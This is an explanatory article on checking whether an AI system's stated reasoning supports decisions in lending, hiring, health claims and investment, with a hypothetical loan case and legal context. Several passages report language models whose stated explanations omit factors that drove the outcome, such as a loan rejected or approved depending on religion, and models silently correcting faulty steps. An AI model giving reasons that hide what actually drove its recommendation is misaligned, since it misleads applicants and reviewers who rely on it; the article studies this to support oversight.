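# Verification checklists for testing whether AI-generated reasoning supports business decisions

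## What does it mean for an AI's reasoning to support a business decision?

Verifying AI-generated reasoning means checking the reasons an AI system gives for a proposed decision before anyone acts on it. The task arises when software prepares a decision for a person to approve, such as a draft loan refusal for a bank officer or a list of candidates for a recruiter to turn down. The software is often a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Given an application and a policy, such a model can write both a decision and fluent reasons for it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a study of refusals in computing and public benefits, states that language models increasingly write the explanations people receive when a rule system denies their request.

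A *recommendation* is the action an AI system proposes, such as approve, refuse, interview or reject. *Stated reasoning* is the text the system gives as its reasons, which may be two sentences in a letter or several pages of working. Researchers use the terms reasoning trace and chain of thought for the longer kind, in which the model writes out a series of intermediate steps before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 from Pythagoras's theorem, adds the three sides and answers 30. Writing out the steps often improves the answer. The steps also appear to show how the model reached its answer, but a reviewer cannot assume that they do.

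A *ground* is a fact or consideration that somebody offers as a reason for a decision. A *legitimate ground* is one that law, policy or sound professional practice allows for that kind of decision.

### An invented loan refusal

In a hypothetical case, a small firm applies for an equipment loan, and the lender's AI system recommends refusal for three reasons.

- (a) Debt coverage is 1.05, below the lender's floor of 1.20. Debt coverage is the income a firm has available for debt payments in a year, divided by the payments due. The AI divided income of 63,000 by payments of 60,000.
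- (b) The firm has traded for only 26 months.
- (c) One customer brings in 45% of sales.

The file and the lender's policy contradict this. Of the 60,000 in payments, 10,000 are for an older loan that the new one will repay, so those payments will stop. The true ratio is 63,000/50,000 = 1.26, which is above the minimum. The policy requires 24 months of trading, and the firm has 26. When one customer accounts for more than 40% of sales, the policy requires a condition on the loan rather than a refusal. If there is no other reason to refuse, the lender should approve the loan with that condition.

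The firm's postcode also affects the model's recommendation, though the stated reasoning does not mention it. With the same figures and a different postcode, the model would recommend refusal less often.

### Four questions that reviewers merge

A reviewer who asks whether the refusal "makes sense" is asking at least four questions at once, and each defect in the loan case falls under a different question.

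1. *Are the stated facts true?* The coverage figure is false. The division itself is correct (63,000/60,000 really is 1.05), so redoing the sum would not expose the error. The reviewer has to open the list of the firm's debts and see which payments will end.
2. *May they count?* The firm has indeed traded for 26 months. But the policy sets the bar at 24, and once a firm has cleared it the lender cannot hold its trading time against it. A true fact has turned up as a ground for refusal where the policy gives it no such role.
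3. *Are they enough for this action?* The 45% is accurate, and the policy does treat dependence on one customer as a concern. What the policy attaches to that concern is a loan condition. Refusal asks more of the fact than it can carry.
4. *Did they produce the recommendation?* Only in part, since the postcode helped to produce it too.

Stated reasoning *supports* a decision when its grounds are true, legitimate and together strong enough to justify the proposed action. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning names the factors that produced the recommendation. None of the three grounds given for the loan refusal supports it, and the stated reasoning is not fully faithful.

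The tests of truth, permission and strength resemble an older standard from informal logic, the study of how people argue in ordinary life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, many systems in that field follow the logicians Johnson and Blair, who held that the premises of a good argument must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. These criteria match the loan questions closely but not exactly. Whether a fact may count depends partly on relevance. For example, 26 months doesn't support a refusal when the minimum is 24. It also depends partly on acceptability, because a true premise can still break the rules of the proceeding in which someone offers it, such as a court hearing. Lending decisions have such rules too, some from law and some from the lender's own policy.

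A reason's strength is a separate matter, because a reason can count in favour of an action and still be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke: that it is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Neither reason settles what to do until somebody weighs them. The entry also describes the distinction philosophers draw between reasons that favour an action and reasons that move the person who acts, which underlies the question about what produced the recommendation. A finance minister may have an excellent reason to tax sugary drinks, that the tax will reduce child obesity, yet introduce it for a different reason, that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

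*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to algorithms. As *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) summarizes it, an explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. A language model's stated reasoning tends to read as both, which is probably why reviewers so easily treat them as the same thing.

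### Why one answer does not settle another

Checking only the recommendation can miss errors in the reasoning. Suppose the firm's income in the loan case were 58,000 and the AI made the same mistake about the old loan, reporting coverage of 0.97. The correct figure is 58,000/50,000 = 1.16, which is still under 1.20, so the policy does call for refusal, but the AI's stated reason is false. An officer who asks only "would I have refused this?" will miss the error. The firm then receives a letter with a wrong number in it, and the error remains uncorrected for the next applicant, where it may change the decision.

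Language models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may calculate the third side of a triangle as 16, then use 13 to get the correct perimeter without mentioning the correction. In a test on definitions of software terms, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models sometimes reached correct verdicts from faulty assumptions, although most would still have done well at spotting false definitions if the test had also required a correct explanation. Training is a likely cause, because it does not directly penalise faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Developers typically train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, without explicitly supervising the steps (*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, 2026).

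A file can also contain good reasons that the conclusion isn't based on. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, the philosopher John Turri imagines two jurors who have heard the same strong evidence. Both correctly conclude that the defendant is guilty, but one believes it because of the evidence and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Epistemologists call the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it the basing relation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* notes that most treat it as necessary for a justified belief. Turri's further cases suggest that it is not sufficient. In one, a juror knows about the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, and bases her verdict on them, but only because tea leaves tell her that such facts point to guilt. Her reasoning is bad even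 though she could honestly list good evidence for her verdict.

That last case also applies to AI systems. If the loan model had written "refused partly because of the postcode", its stated reasoning would have been more faithful but no better supported. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful account may report the model's own unsound reasoning.

Muralidharan and Savulescu give some reason to doubt that a reviewer should care about faithfulness once support is in place. They argue that an algorithm's "justifiability", meaning its ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, does more for procedural fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision than the openness of its inner workings. This is fairly persuasive for a single file. If coverage really is 1.16 and the floor is 1.20, the refusal follows from the policy, whatever influence the postcode had.

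The argument weakens where policy leaves room for judgment and the same model handles many files. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows two loan applications that differ by one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, rejected one and approved the other. Neither explanation cites religion. The rejection describes the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval describes the same ratio as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations might well find it reasonable, because the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

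A factor that the reasoning leaves out may still be a legitimate basis for the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, and they leave open whether the attribute should matter, since that depends on the task. In the loan case, the reasoning is unfaithful because the postcode affects the decision without being mentioned. Whether a lender may consider a postcode at all is a separate question that no experiment on the model can answer.

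Researchers disagree about how much an explanation can leave out and still be faithful, though none demand a record of every internal computation. Barez and colleagues ask that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that explanations in ordinary language are always compressed, so a missing factor may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, but it matters less to a lender. A loan officer needs to know about any factor that can turn an approval into a refusal, whether its absence is called incompleteness or unfaithfulness. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree makes it possible to distinguish small omissions from large ones.

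An explanation can pass all four questions and still leave out a reason that matters to the decision. In one of Arunkumar's test cases, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the rules, either fact alone bars admission. A language model explains the refusal by citing only the assets. The explanation is true, cites a proper rule, names a sufficient reason and reflects a rule that did apply. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because it still owns the home. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar examined, almost all refusals with two or more separate reasons could not be reversed by fixing just one. Arunkumar counted possible combinations of facts rather than real applicants, so the finding doesn't show how often families run into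 this problem.

Logicians distinguish linked premises, which support a conclusion only in combination, from convergent premises, each of which is a separate reason for it. If one linked premise is false, the argument fails. The three grounds for refusing the loan are convergent, so even after correcting the coverage figure to 1.26, the officer still has to address both the objection about trading time and the one about the large customer before overturning the recommendation.

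### What a verification checklist is

A *verification checklist* is a short, fixed list of questions that a reviewer answers about one recommendation and its stated reasoning. Each question comes with a note on what evidence would answer it and what follows if the answer is no. For the loan, one question might be, "Which debts make up the payments figure, and will all of them continue once this loan is in place?" The reviewer can answer it by checking the file, and the ratio depends on the answer.

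Fact-checks and model audits overlap with checking whether reasoning supports a decision, but they don't replace it. A fact-check compares statements with their sources. In the loan refusal, it would catch the coverage figure if the checker opened the list of debts, but it would pass the 26 months and the 45% because both are true. A model audit examines the AI system across many cases, measuring its error rates and how its output changes when the input does. It is well suited to finding the effect of the postcode, but it can't show an officer whether this firm's 60,000 includes a loan that is about to end. A checklist can use the same method on a small scale by including a counterfactual test, in which the reviewer changes one feature of a case, keeps the rest fixed and sees whether the recommendation changes.

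A sign-off form records that a named person approved the decision, and an organisation can have a complete set of these forms without anyone having tested any of the reasons. Brandes separates four questions about a decision record: whether it has the required form, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was right. This separation draws partly on administrative law, which treats a failure to give adequate reasons as a different defect from an error of substance. Brandes then tested an automatic format check on decision records invented for the study. The check accepted a record in which the claim, the rule applied, the limits and the route of challenge were all empty. A false record passed every automatic check in the study, including stricter ones that Brandes added.

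The form loses a safeguard when AI prepares the file. When a junior colleague prepared it, the person signing could ask how a figure came about and hold that colleague to the answer. An AI system can also generate an explanation, but Ng and Ng observe in an opinion column for the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard* that this is one more piece of generated text. They compare the reviewer to a chef asked to approve a finished dish, who can judge the taste but cannot reconstruct what went into the pot. They advise reviewers to examine the evidence, the assumptions and the path to the answer closely enough to make the judgment their own. In the loan case, that would mean working out the 1.26 from the firm's own debts before reading further into the reasons for refusal.

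## Where do the legitimate grounds for a decision come from?

The loan officer in the invented case had to know the lender's policy to reject two of the AI's reasons, the short trading time and the large customer. A reviewer who learns what counts from the AI's own reasons has nothing to compare them with. So somebody has to write down the grounds for this type of decision before any reviewer reads a recommendation.

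### A register of grounds

A *register of grounds* is a table of the considerations that bear on one type of decision, arranged by how they may count. *Required* grounds must be part of any sound reasoning. *Permitted* grounds may count but need not come up. *Forbidden* grounds get no weight. Grounds *permitted only with further evidence* may count once somebody has produced a specified kind of proof. A possible proxy for a protected trait, such as a postcode in a racially segregated city, usually belongs in this last category.

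Each entry names an authority and a threshold. The authority is the statute, contract or policy that gives the ground its status. The threshold is the value at which the ground starts to matter, together with what follows when a case crosses it. Without that second part, a reviewer could confirm that 45% of sales is over the limit and still wave through a refusal that the policy does not allow. If the invented lender were in the United States, part of its register might read like this:

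| Required | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted only with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt coverage, counting only debts that continue after the new loan. Authority: credit policy. Threshold: 1.20; below it, refuse. | One customer's share of sales. Authority: credit policy. Threshold: above 40%, add a loan condition. | Race, religion or sex of the owners. Authority: Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Threshold: none; any weight is too much. | The firm's postcode. Authority: credit policy. Threshold: a study showing that it predicts losses beyond what the accounts predict, and that it does not stand in for race. |
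| Trading time. Authority: credit policy. Threshold: 24 months; below it, refuse. | Late payments on business debts. Authority: credit policy. Threshold: two in a year, ask the firm to explain. | An owner's receipt of public assistance, as a mark against the firm. Authority: Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Threshold: none. | An owner's age. Authority: Regulation B. Threshold: a statistically validated scoring system that gives no negative value to an age of 62 or over. |

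The entry on age comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It lets a lender use age as a predictive factor in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The definition covers the repayment data behind the system, the methods for developing and validating it, and periodic revalidation. An officer who judges files by hand has much less room to consider age. A language model that reads a file and writes a recommendation does not obviously meet the definition, since nobody fitted it to a sample of the lender's own good and bad loans. A lender may therefore be allowed to use an applicant's age in one piece of software but not in another.

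When authorities conflict, the higher one takes precedence. A policy can be stricter than the law (most lenders decline plenty of business they could lawfully accept), but it can't permit what a statute forbids.

Entries also need dates. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, argues that most health insurers can cite the current basis for a denial, but far fewer can show the rules and data as they stood when they issued it. The article comes from a vendor, CureIS Healthcare, and gives no figures for this claim. Still, the advice to keep old versions is sound, as US credit law since 2025 shows.

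### Credit

US law lets lenders choose their own criteria for granting credit, apart from a short list of forbidden grounds. When a lender refuses an application, Regulation B requires it to state the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

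Business applicants have weaker versions of these rights. Lenders may notify small firms orally, and larger firms have to ask for their reasons. If the postcode was a principal reason for refusing the equipment loan, a statement of reasons that omits it breaks the rule, even if the postcode is a lawful ground.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, twice applied this duty to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms, and in announcing it the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders who use such models still owe applicants specific reasons. The CFPB (2023) later said that a lender may not tick a reason from the checklist on the agency's sample refusal form when none of those listed accurately describes the reason for the model's refusal. The same problem can arise with any fixed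 list, since people completing a form tend to pick the nearest match.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The agency's notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but directs the CFPB not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The duty that the circulars interpreted comes from Regulation B and still applies, so a register should cite the regulation. Compliance guides that still present the 2022 circular as current are out of date, though most of their advice on this point remains correct.

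A larger change affects neutral factors such as the postcode. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral factor could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group more than others, whatever the lender intended. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, and that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains, so lenders still cannot treat applicants differently because of a protected trait.

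Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) says disparate impact still matters for home loans, through the Fair Housing Act, and under state laws that recognise it. The article predicts that the rule will matter most for other lending, including some small-business credit with no link to residential property, such as the invented equipment loan. A US lender that tested its use of postcodes because of the effects test no longer has that federal reason to do so, but it still has to consider state law and the risk that a court rejects the new rule. A lender that chooses postcodes because of their residents' race is still breaking federal law. A careful lender would probably leave the postcode in the same column and change the authority listed beside it.

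In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an applicant's right to an explanation of an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A formula or a description of every step in the computation would not satisfy that duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might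 be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to reporting a counterfactual test.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter, at least for individuals. The ruling doesn't settle which factors a lender may use. It applies to automated decisions, and only to personal data, so a limited company refused an equipment loan could not invoke it. A decision can still count as automated when a human signs it. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that the Court's earlier *SCHUFA* judgment treats a credit score as an automated decision in its own right when a third party "draws strongly" on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's article on automated decisions, so an entry that cites these judgments should record when somebody last checked them.

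### Hiring

No US statute lists what an employer may consider. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race, colour, religion, sex and national origin as grounds, and other statutes add age and disability. Employers decide which other grounds to use. When a rejected candidate sues, courts apply two tests that judges developed.

The test of *job-relatedness* comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and the company had not shown that either predicted how well people did the work. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful without finding any intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote the test into Title VII, which now requires a practice with such an effect to be job-related for the position in question and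 consistent with business necessity.

In a hiring register, a diploma therefore belongs among the grounds permitted only with further evidence, in this case proof that it relates to the duties of the job. An AI screening tool that ranks candidates by their resemblance to past hires needs the same proof. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so candidates can still bring their own suits under Title VII. State law may go further. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected classes when they use AI in hiring.

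*Pretext* concerns intent. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an aircraft maker refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil-rights activist. The company's stated reason was that he had taken part in an illegal protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The Supreme Court set out an order of proof:

1. The candidate shows enough to raise a suspicion, typically that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and lost out while the employer kept looking.
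2. The employer states a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. It need not prove at this stage that the reason moved it.
3. The candidate may then show that the reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one.

Green had joined the protest, and the Court accepted that an employer may refuse to rehire someone for it. The open question was whether the company had refused him for that reason. The Court called it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who took part in acts of comparable seriousness. Comparing two AI explanations follows the same logic, although showing that a model's stated reasons did not drive its recommendation takes other methods ("How can reviewers test whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation?"). In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups bring discrimination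 claims under the same standard as everyone else.

In pretext cases, many US courts do not hold an employer liable if it honestly believed a reason that turned out to be false, because a mistake is not discrimination. This rule fits AI awkwardly, because a language model has no honest belief in that sense and a manager who repeats its reasons may have no view of their own. It is hard to predict how courts will handle this. An employer that can produce a dated register and show that a manager checked the reason against it is in a better position than one that can show only the model's text.

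A hiring register also has to cover the initial screening. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, a commentary from a New Zealand advisory firm, argues that filtering someone out is itself a decision, and that a manager who signs off a shortlist never sees the candidates who were left off it. Strydom writes about New Zealand law, but the reasoning readily applies elsewhere. If only the person reading the shortlist applies the register, nobody has tested the reasons for most of the rejections.

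### Health-insurance claims

Most US health policies cover only care that is *medically necessary*. Under the American Medical Association's widely used definition, a service qualifies if a prudent physician would provide it in line with generally accepted standards of practice, in a clinically appropriate amount and setting, and not primarily for someone's economic benefit or convenience. The grounds for a coverage decision come from the insurance contract and clinical guidelines. The patient's record is also a required ground, because no one can apply this definition using only a diagnosis.

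Recent state laws mostly regulate who decides. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer denies a claim for lack of medical necessity or directly denies prior authorization (approval before treatment). The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An earlier version, as summarised by the Arizona House of Representatives, would have banned the use of AI to deny these requests. The enacted text doesn't mention AI and applies equally to recommendations from a nurse, a rule engine or a language model.

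In the register, the AI's recommendation is therefore a ground permitted only with further evidence, so "the system advised denial" can never be the whole reason. The Act doesn't define "independent" or "solely", which leaves open how much more the director needs. A director who skims the chart and agrees with the software has arguably complied. The written record gives patients somewhat more to use in a dispute. According to the same House summary, existing Arizona law requires the written determination to include its basis, the criteria, the clinical reasons and the rationale, and allows a patient to take the dispute to an external independent reviewer.

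California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires an insurer's AI tool to base its determinations on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, not solely on group data. It also allows only licensed clinicians to deny care for lack of medical necessity. "Patients like this one usually go home after ten days" is therefore a weak ground for a decision in California unless this patient's chart supports it.

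### Investment and project selection

When a company chooses between a new warehouse and a software upgrade, the legitimate grounds come from its own criteria, since no statute lists them. The law sets limits on the choice through sanctions, insider-trading rules and the terms on which investors provided their money. Within those limits, often nobody has written the company's criteria down precisely enough for anyone to use them to show that a reason is wrong.

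Suppose a firm requires an annual return of 10%, and its AI system recommends rejecting a proposed warehouse because the return falls short. The central forecast for the project is 12% and the pessimistic one is 7%. If the firm hasn't specified which forecast the 10% applies to, reviewers can't tell whether the stated reason is true. The firm has to specify the measure, the forecast and the period when it sets the threshold.

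The authority in such a register would be a dated decision that the investment committee made before proposals arrived. A committee that writes its criteria after seeing the proposals can fit those criteria to the proposal it already likes. An AI system makes this easier because it can produce a respectable-sounding criterion for any outcome. "Lack of strategic fit," for example, might be a proper ground, but only if the committee has said what the strategy is and what would count as not fitting it.

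### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for recruitment and for assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not systems for choosing a company's own projects. Two of the Act's articles concern reasons and review.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust them, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 86 applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It gives that person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements from the organisation that used the system. Neither article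 states which grounds are legitimate, so a reviewer still needs a register of those grounds to know when to use the powers in Article 14.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections of the Act that contain Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, confirms the December 2027 date for recruitment and creditworthiness systems.

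The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It sits outside the postponed sections, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date and the one given in guides written before the amendment (for example Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*). But the right covers only decisions that use a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless the design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. On the more natural reading, Article 86 gives a rejected job applicant little before December 2027, and perhaps little afterwards if the employer keeps an old system. A court might disagree, so an organisation that wants to avoid that risk can prepare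 the explanation now. The new Article 4, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), already requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although they need not guarantee any particular level.

### Grounds that do not fit the columns

Some factors predict outcomes even though nobody can explain why. For example, a lender's model might find that firms applying between midnight and five in the morning default more often. US credit law is lenient about such factors. The commentary on Regulation B gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that lenders must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. Hiring law is stricter when a factor excludes a larger share of a protected group than of other applicants, because the employer must then show that the factor relates to the job.

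There is a case for admitting factors that predict well but have no known causal link to the outcome. A lender wants a score to predict, and requiring an explanation for each factor mostly rewards people who are good at inventing explanations. But a correlation without a known cause may vanish when conditions change, and it may stand in for something forbidden (night-time applicants might be mostly shift workers, or recent immigrants with day jobs). The applicant can't contest it either. Such a factor belongs among the grounds that need further evidence, with a threshold that includes performance on files the model has not seen, a comparison across protected groups and an expiry date. It also seems wrong to refuse an applicant on that factor alone, though this is a judgment about fairness that no statute settles.

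A policy may also omit a factor that is lawful and plainly relevant. Suppose the AI recommends refusing the equipment loan because a former supplier is suing the firm for more than the firm is worth, and the lender's policy doesn't mention lawsuits. If the register prohibits factors the policy omits, the officer has to ignore a fact that could bankrupt the borrower. But if it permits them, an AI system that can find something unusual in any file will always have another ground to offer. Applicants would also be treated unevenly, and in US discrimination cases an organisation's departure from its own written policy can serve as evidence of pretext. The register should therefore state a default, which should probably be to refer the question to the policy's owner. The officer sets the ground aside until the owner rules on it, and the ruling is entered in the register for every later applicant.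 The same default should cover omitted facts that help the applicant, such as a new three-year contract with a hospital.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as a legitimate ground. Two specialists may differ on whether a patient with back pain should try six weeks of physiotherapy before the insurer pays for a scan. Part of such a dispute is usually factual, such as how often an early scan changes the treatment, and data can narrow it. The rest concerns how much delay a patient should bear to avoid an unnecessary scan, which data on scans can't settle. Averaging the two opinions into "three weeks" would produce a threshold that neither specialist defends. It is better to record both positions, who chose between them, and the date the choice will be reviewed. A reviewer who disagrees with the choice can then object to the entry while accepting that an AI recommendation that followed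 it rested on a legitimate ground.

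## How is a checklist built from those grounds?

A register of grounds can run to dozens of entries, and an officer with twenty files to clear in a morning won't check every entry for each file. A checklist therefore covers only the points where a recommendation is most likely to go wrong, and turns each into a task with a visible result. Choosing those points takes more work than wording the checklist items.

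### Start from the errors

The designer first specifies the decision to be checked and identifies the most expensive mistakes. "Reviewing equipment loans" is too broad. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, it loses a customer and the interest, probably because the AI counted too much against the firm, such as a debt that is about to end. When a lender wrongly approves one, it can lose the whole loan, probably because the AI missed something, such as another debt. Recommendations to refuse and to approve therefore need different checklists. The one below is for refusals.

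Next the designer collects errors and near misses, as aviation has long done. For *Cockpit Checklists*, a 1993 study of how airline pilots use checklists, Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched three databases of accidents and incidents. One database holds voluntary reports from pilots and controllers. These are a biased sample, since people choose what to report, but they describe how an incident happened and sometimes how to prevent another.

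A lender's nearest equivalents are complaints it upheld, refusal letters it had to correct, and recommendations that an officer rejected at the last moment. For each one, the designer notes what the AI wrote, what was true, and which document showed it. These cases include only errors that somebody caught, so the designer should also rework some unchallenged refusals from the original documents.

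Interviews fill some of the gaps. An officer who is asked "What do you look for?" will probably recite the credit policy, so it is more useful to ask about one loan that the officer almost got wrong. The interviewer can then go slowly through what the officer believed at the time, what made them look again, and which page they turned to. An officer might remember nearly refusing a loan to a bakery because of the payments on its old oven, until she noticed that the new loan would pay off the oven. The interviewer can take the coverage item almost word for word from that story.

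A group can look for errors that haven't happened yet, or that nobody has noticed, by holding a *premortem*. The technique comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, and *Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) recommends it for corporate plans. Participants imagine that the worst has already happened and make up a story about how. A lender's staff might imagine a newspaper report that the bank's AI refuses firms in one postcode more often than identical firms in another.

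Experts then have to agree on which errors the checklist should include. *Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports* describes a similar task, since a psychiatric report is also an expert's written reasoning. The researchers adapted a published sequence: a draft, Delphi rounds, a pilot test, a final Delphi round and a weighting of the items. In a Delphi round, experts rate each proposal separately, see the group's ratings and then rate it again, which makes it harder for the most senior person to decide the outcome.

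### Take the rationale apart

A list of past errors doesn't show where in a new piece of reasoning to look for them. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way of dividing arguments into parts in 1958. In the model, as *GroundWork* (2026) sets it out, evidence supports a *claim*. A *warrant*, often unstated, is the rule that makes the evidence relevant, and *backing* supports the warrant. A *qualifier* limits the claim, and a *rebuttal* challenges it. (Toulmin's own word for the evidence is "grounds".) The loan refusal's point about the large customer divides like this:

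- Claim: the lender should refuse the loan.
- Evidence: one customer brings in 45% of sales.
- Warrant, unstated: a lender should refuse any firm that depends so heavily on one customer.
- Backing: none. The credit policy backs a different warrant, that the lender should add a condition.
- Possible rebuttal: the customer has signed a long contract.

An officer can now accept the 45% and still reject the step from it to refusal.

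The coverage figure also depends on the unstated warrant that every debt in the payments total will still exist once the new loan is in place. An officer will not find this warrant by checking every sentence of the rationale.

Writing out a missing warrant is harder than it looks. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes an experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2024) in which two experts judged warrants. A warrant had to explain fully how the reason leads to the claim, it could not be trivial, and the claim had to depend on it, whether or not the reader agreed with it. The experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and only 45.5% of those written by people. Current models may do better. The low acceptance rate for human-written warrants is a good reason to take the warrant from the policy if the policy contains one, and otherwise to have a second person check the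 warrant.

### Ask how that kind of argument fails

Arguments of the same kind tend to fail in the same places. Philosophers call the common patterns *argumentation schemes*, and *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) collects 65 of them. One is the argument from cause to effect: generally, if A occurs, B will or might occur; in this case A occurs; so in this case B will or might occur. Each scheme comes with *critical questions* that test its weak points. Walton and colleagues credit the method to Arthur Hastings, whose 1963 doctoral thesis also treated one premise of each scheme as a Toulmin warrant. In the causal scheme, the warrant is the generalisation that A leads to B.

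Most of these arguments are *defeasible*, meaning it can be reasonable to accept the conclusion for now and drop it if an exception is found. An unanswered critical question may be enough to defeat such an argument. The table applies five schemes to a loan file, with the questions reworded for a lender.

| Scheme | In a loan rationale | Question to ask | Record to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established rule | "Coverage is below 1.20, so policy requires refusal." | Does the current policy attach this action to this fact, and does an exception apply? | Credit policy |
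| Cause to effect | "If the largest customer leaves, repayments will stop." | What could prevent that here? | Customer contract |
| Sign | "Late payments show that the firm is short of cash." | What else could explain them? | Letters from suppliers |
| Analogy | "Similar firms have defaulted." | Which firms, and how do they differ from this one? | Lender's record of losses |
| Expert opinion | "The credit bureau considers the firm risky." | What did the bureau report, when, and about which firm? | Bureau's report |

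The direction of a causal argument also matters. The 2017 article *Argumentation Schemes* (Macagno, Walton and Reed) uses the example that fever causes fast breathing. If a man has a fever, one can infer that he is breathing fast, but fast breathing shows only that he might have a fever, because he may have been running. The inference from late payments to a shortage of cash has the same weakness, because a firm may also withhold payment over a faulty delivery.

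Reviewers shouldn't have to learn any of this vocabulary. Macagno and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many schemes to use easily and that students often confuse them. But one lender's AI probably relies on only a handful of patterns, which the designer can find by sorting a few dozen past rationales. The questions are also an incomplete test. *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011) calls Walton's questions about experts useful but "fairly unsystematic". In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a stricter standard record, in which software must label the type of each claim before testing it. They haven't yet measured whether such records improve decisions.

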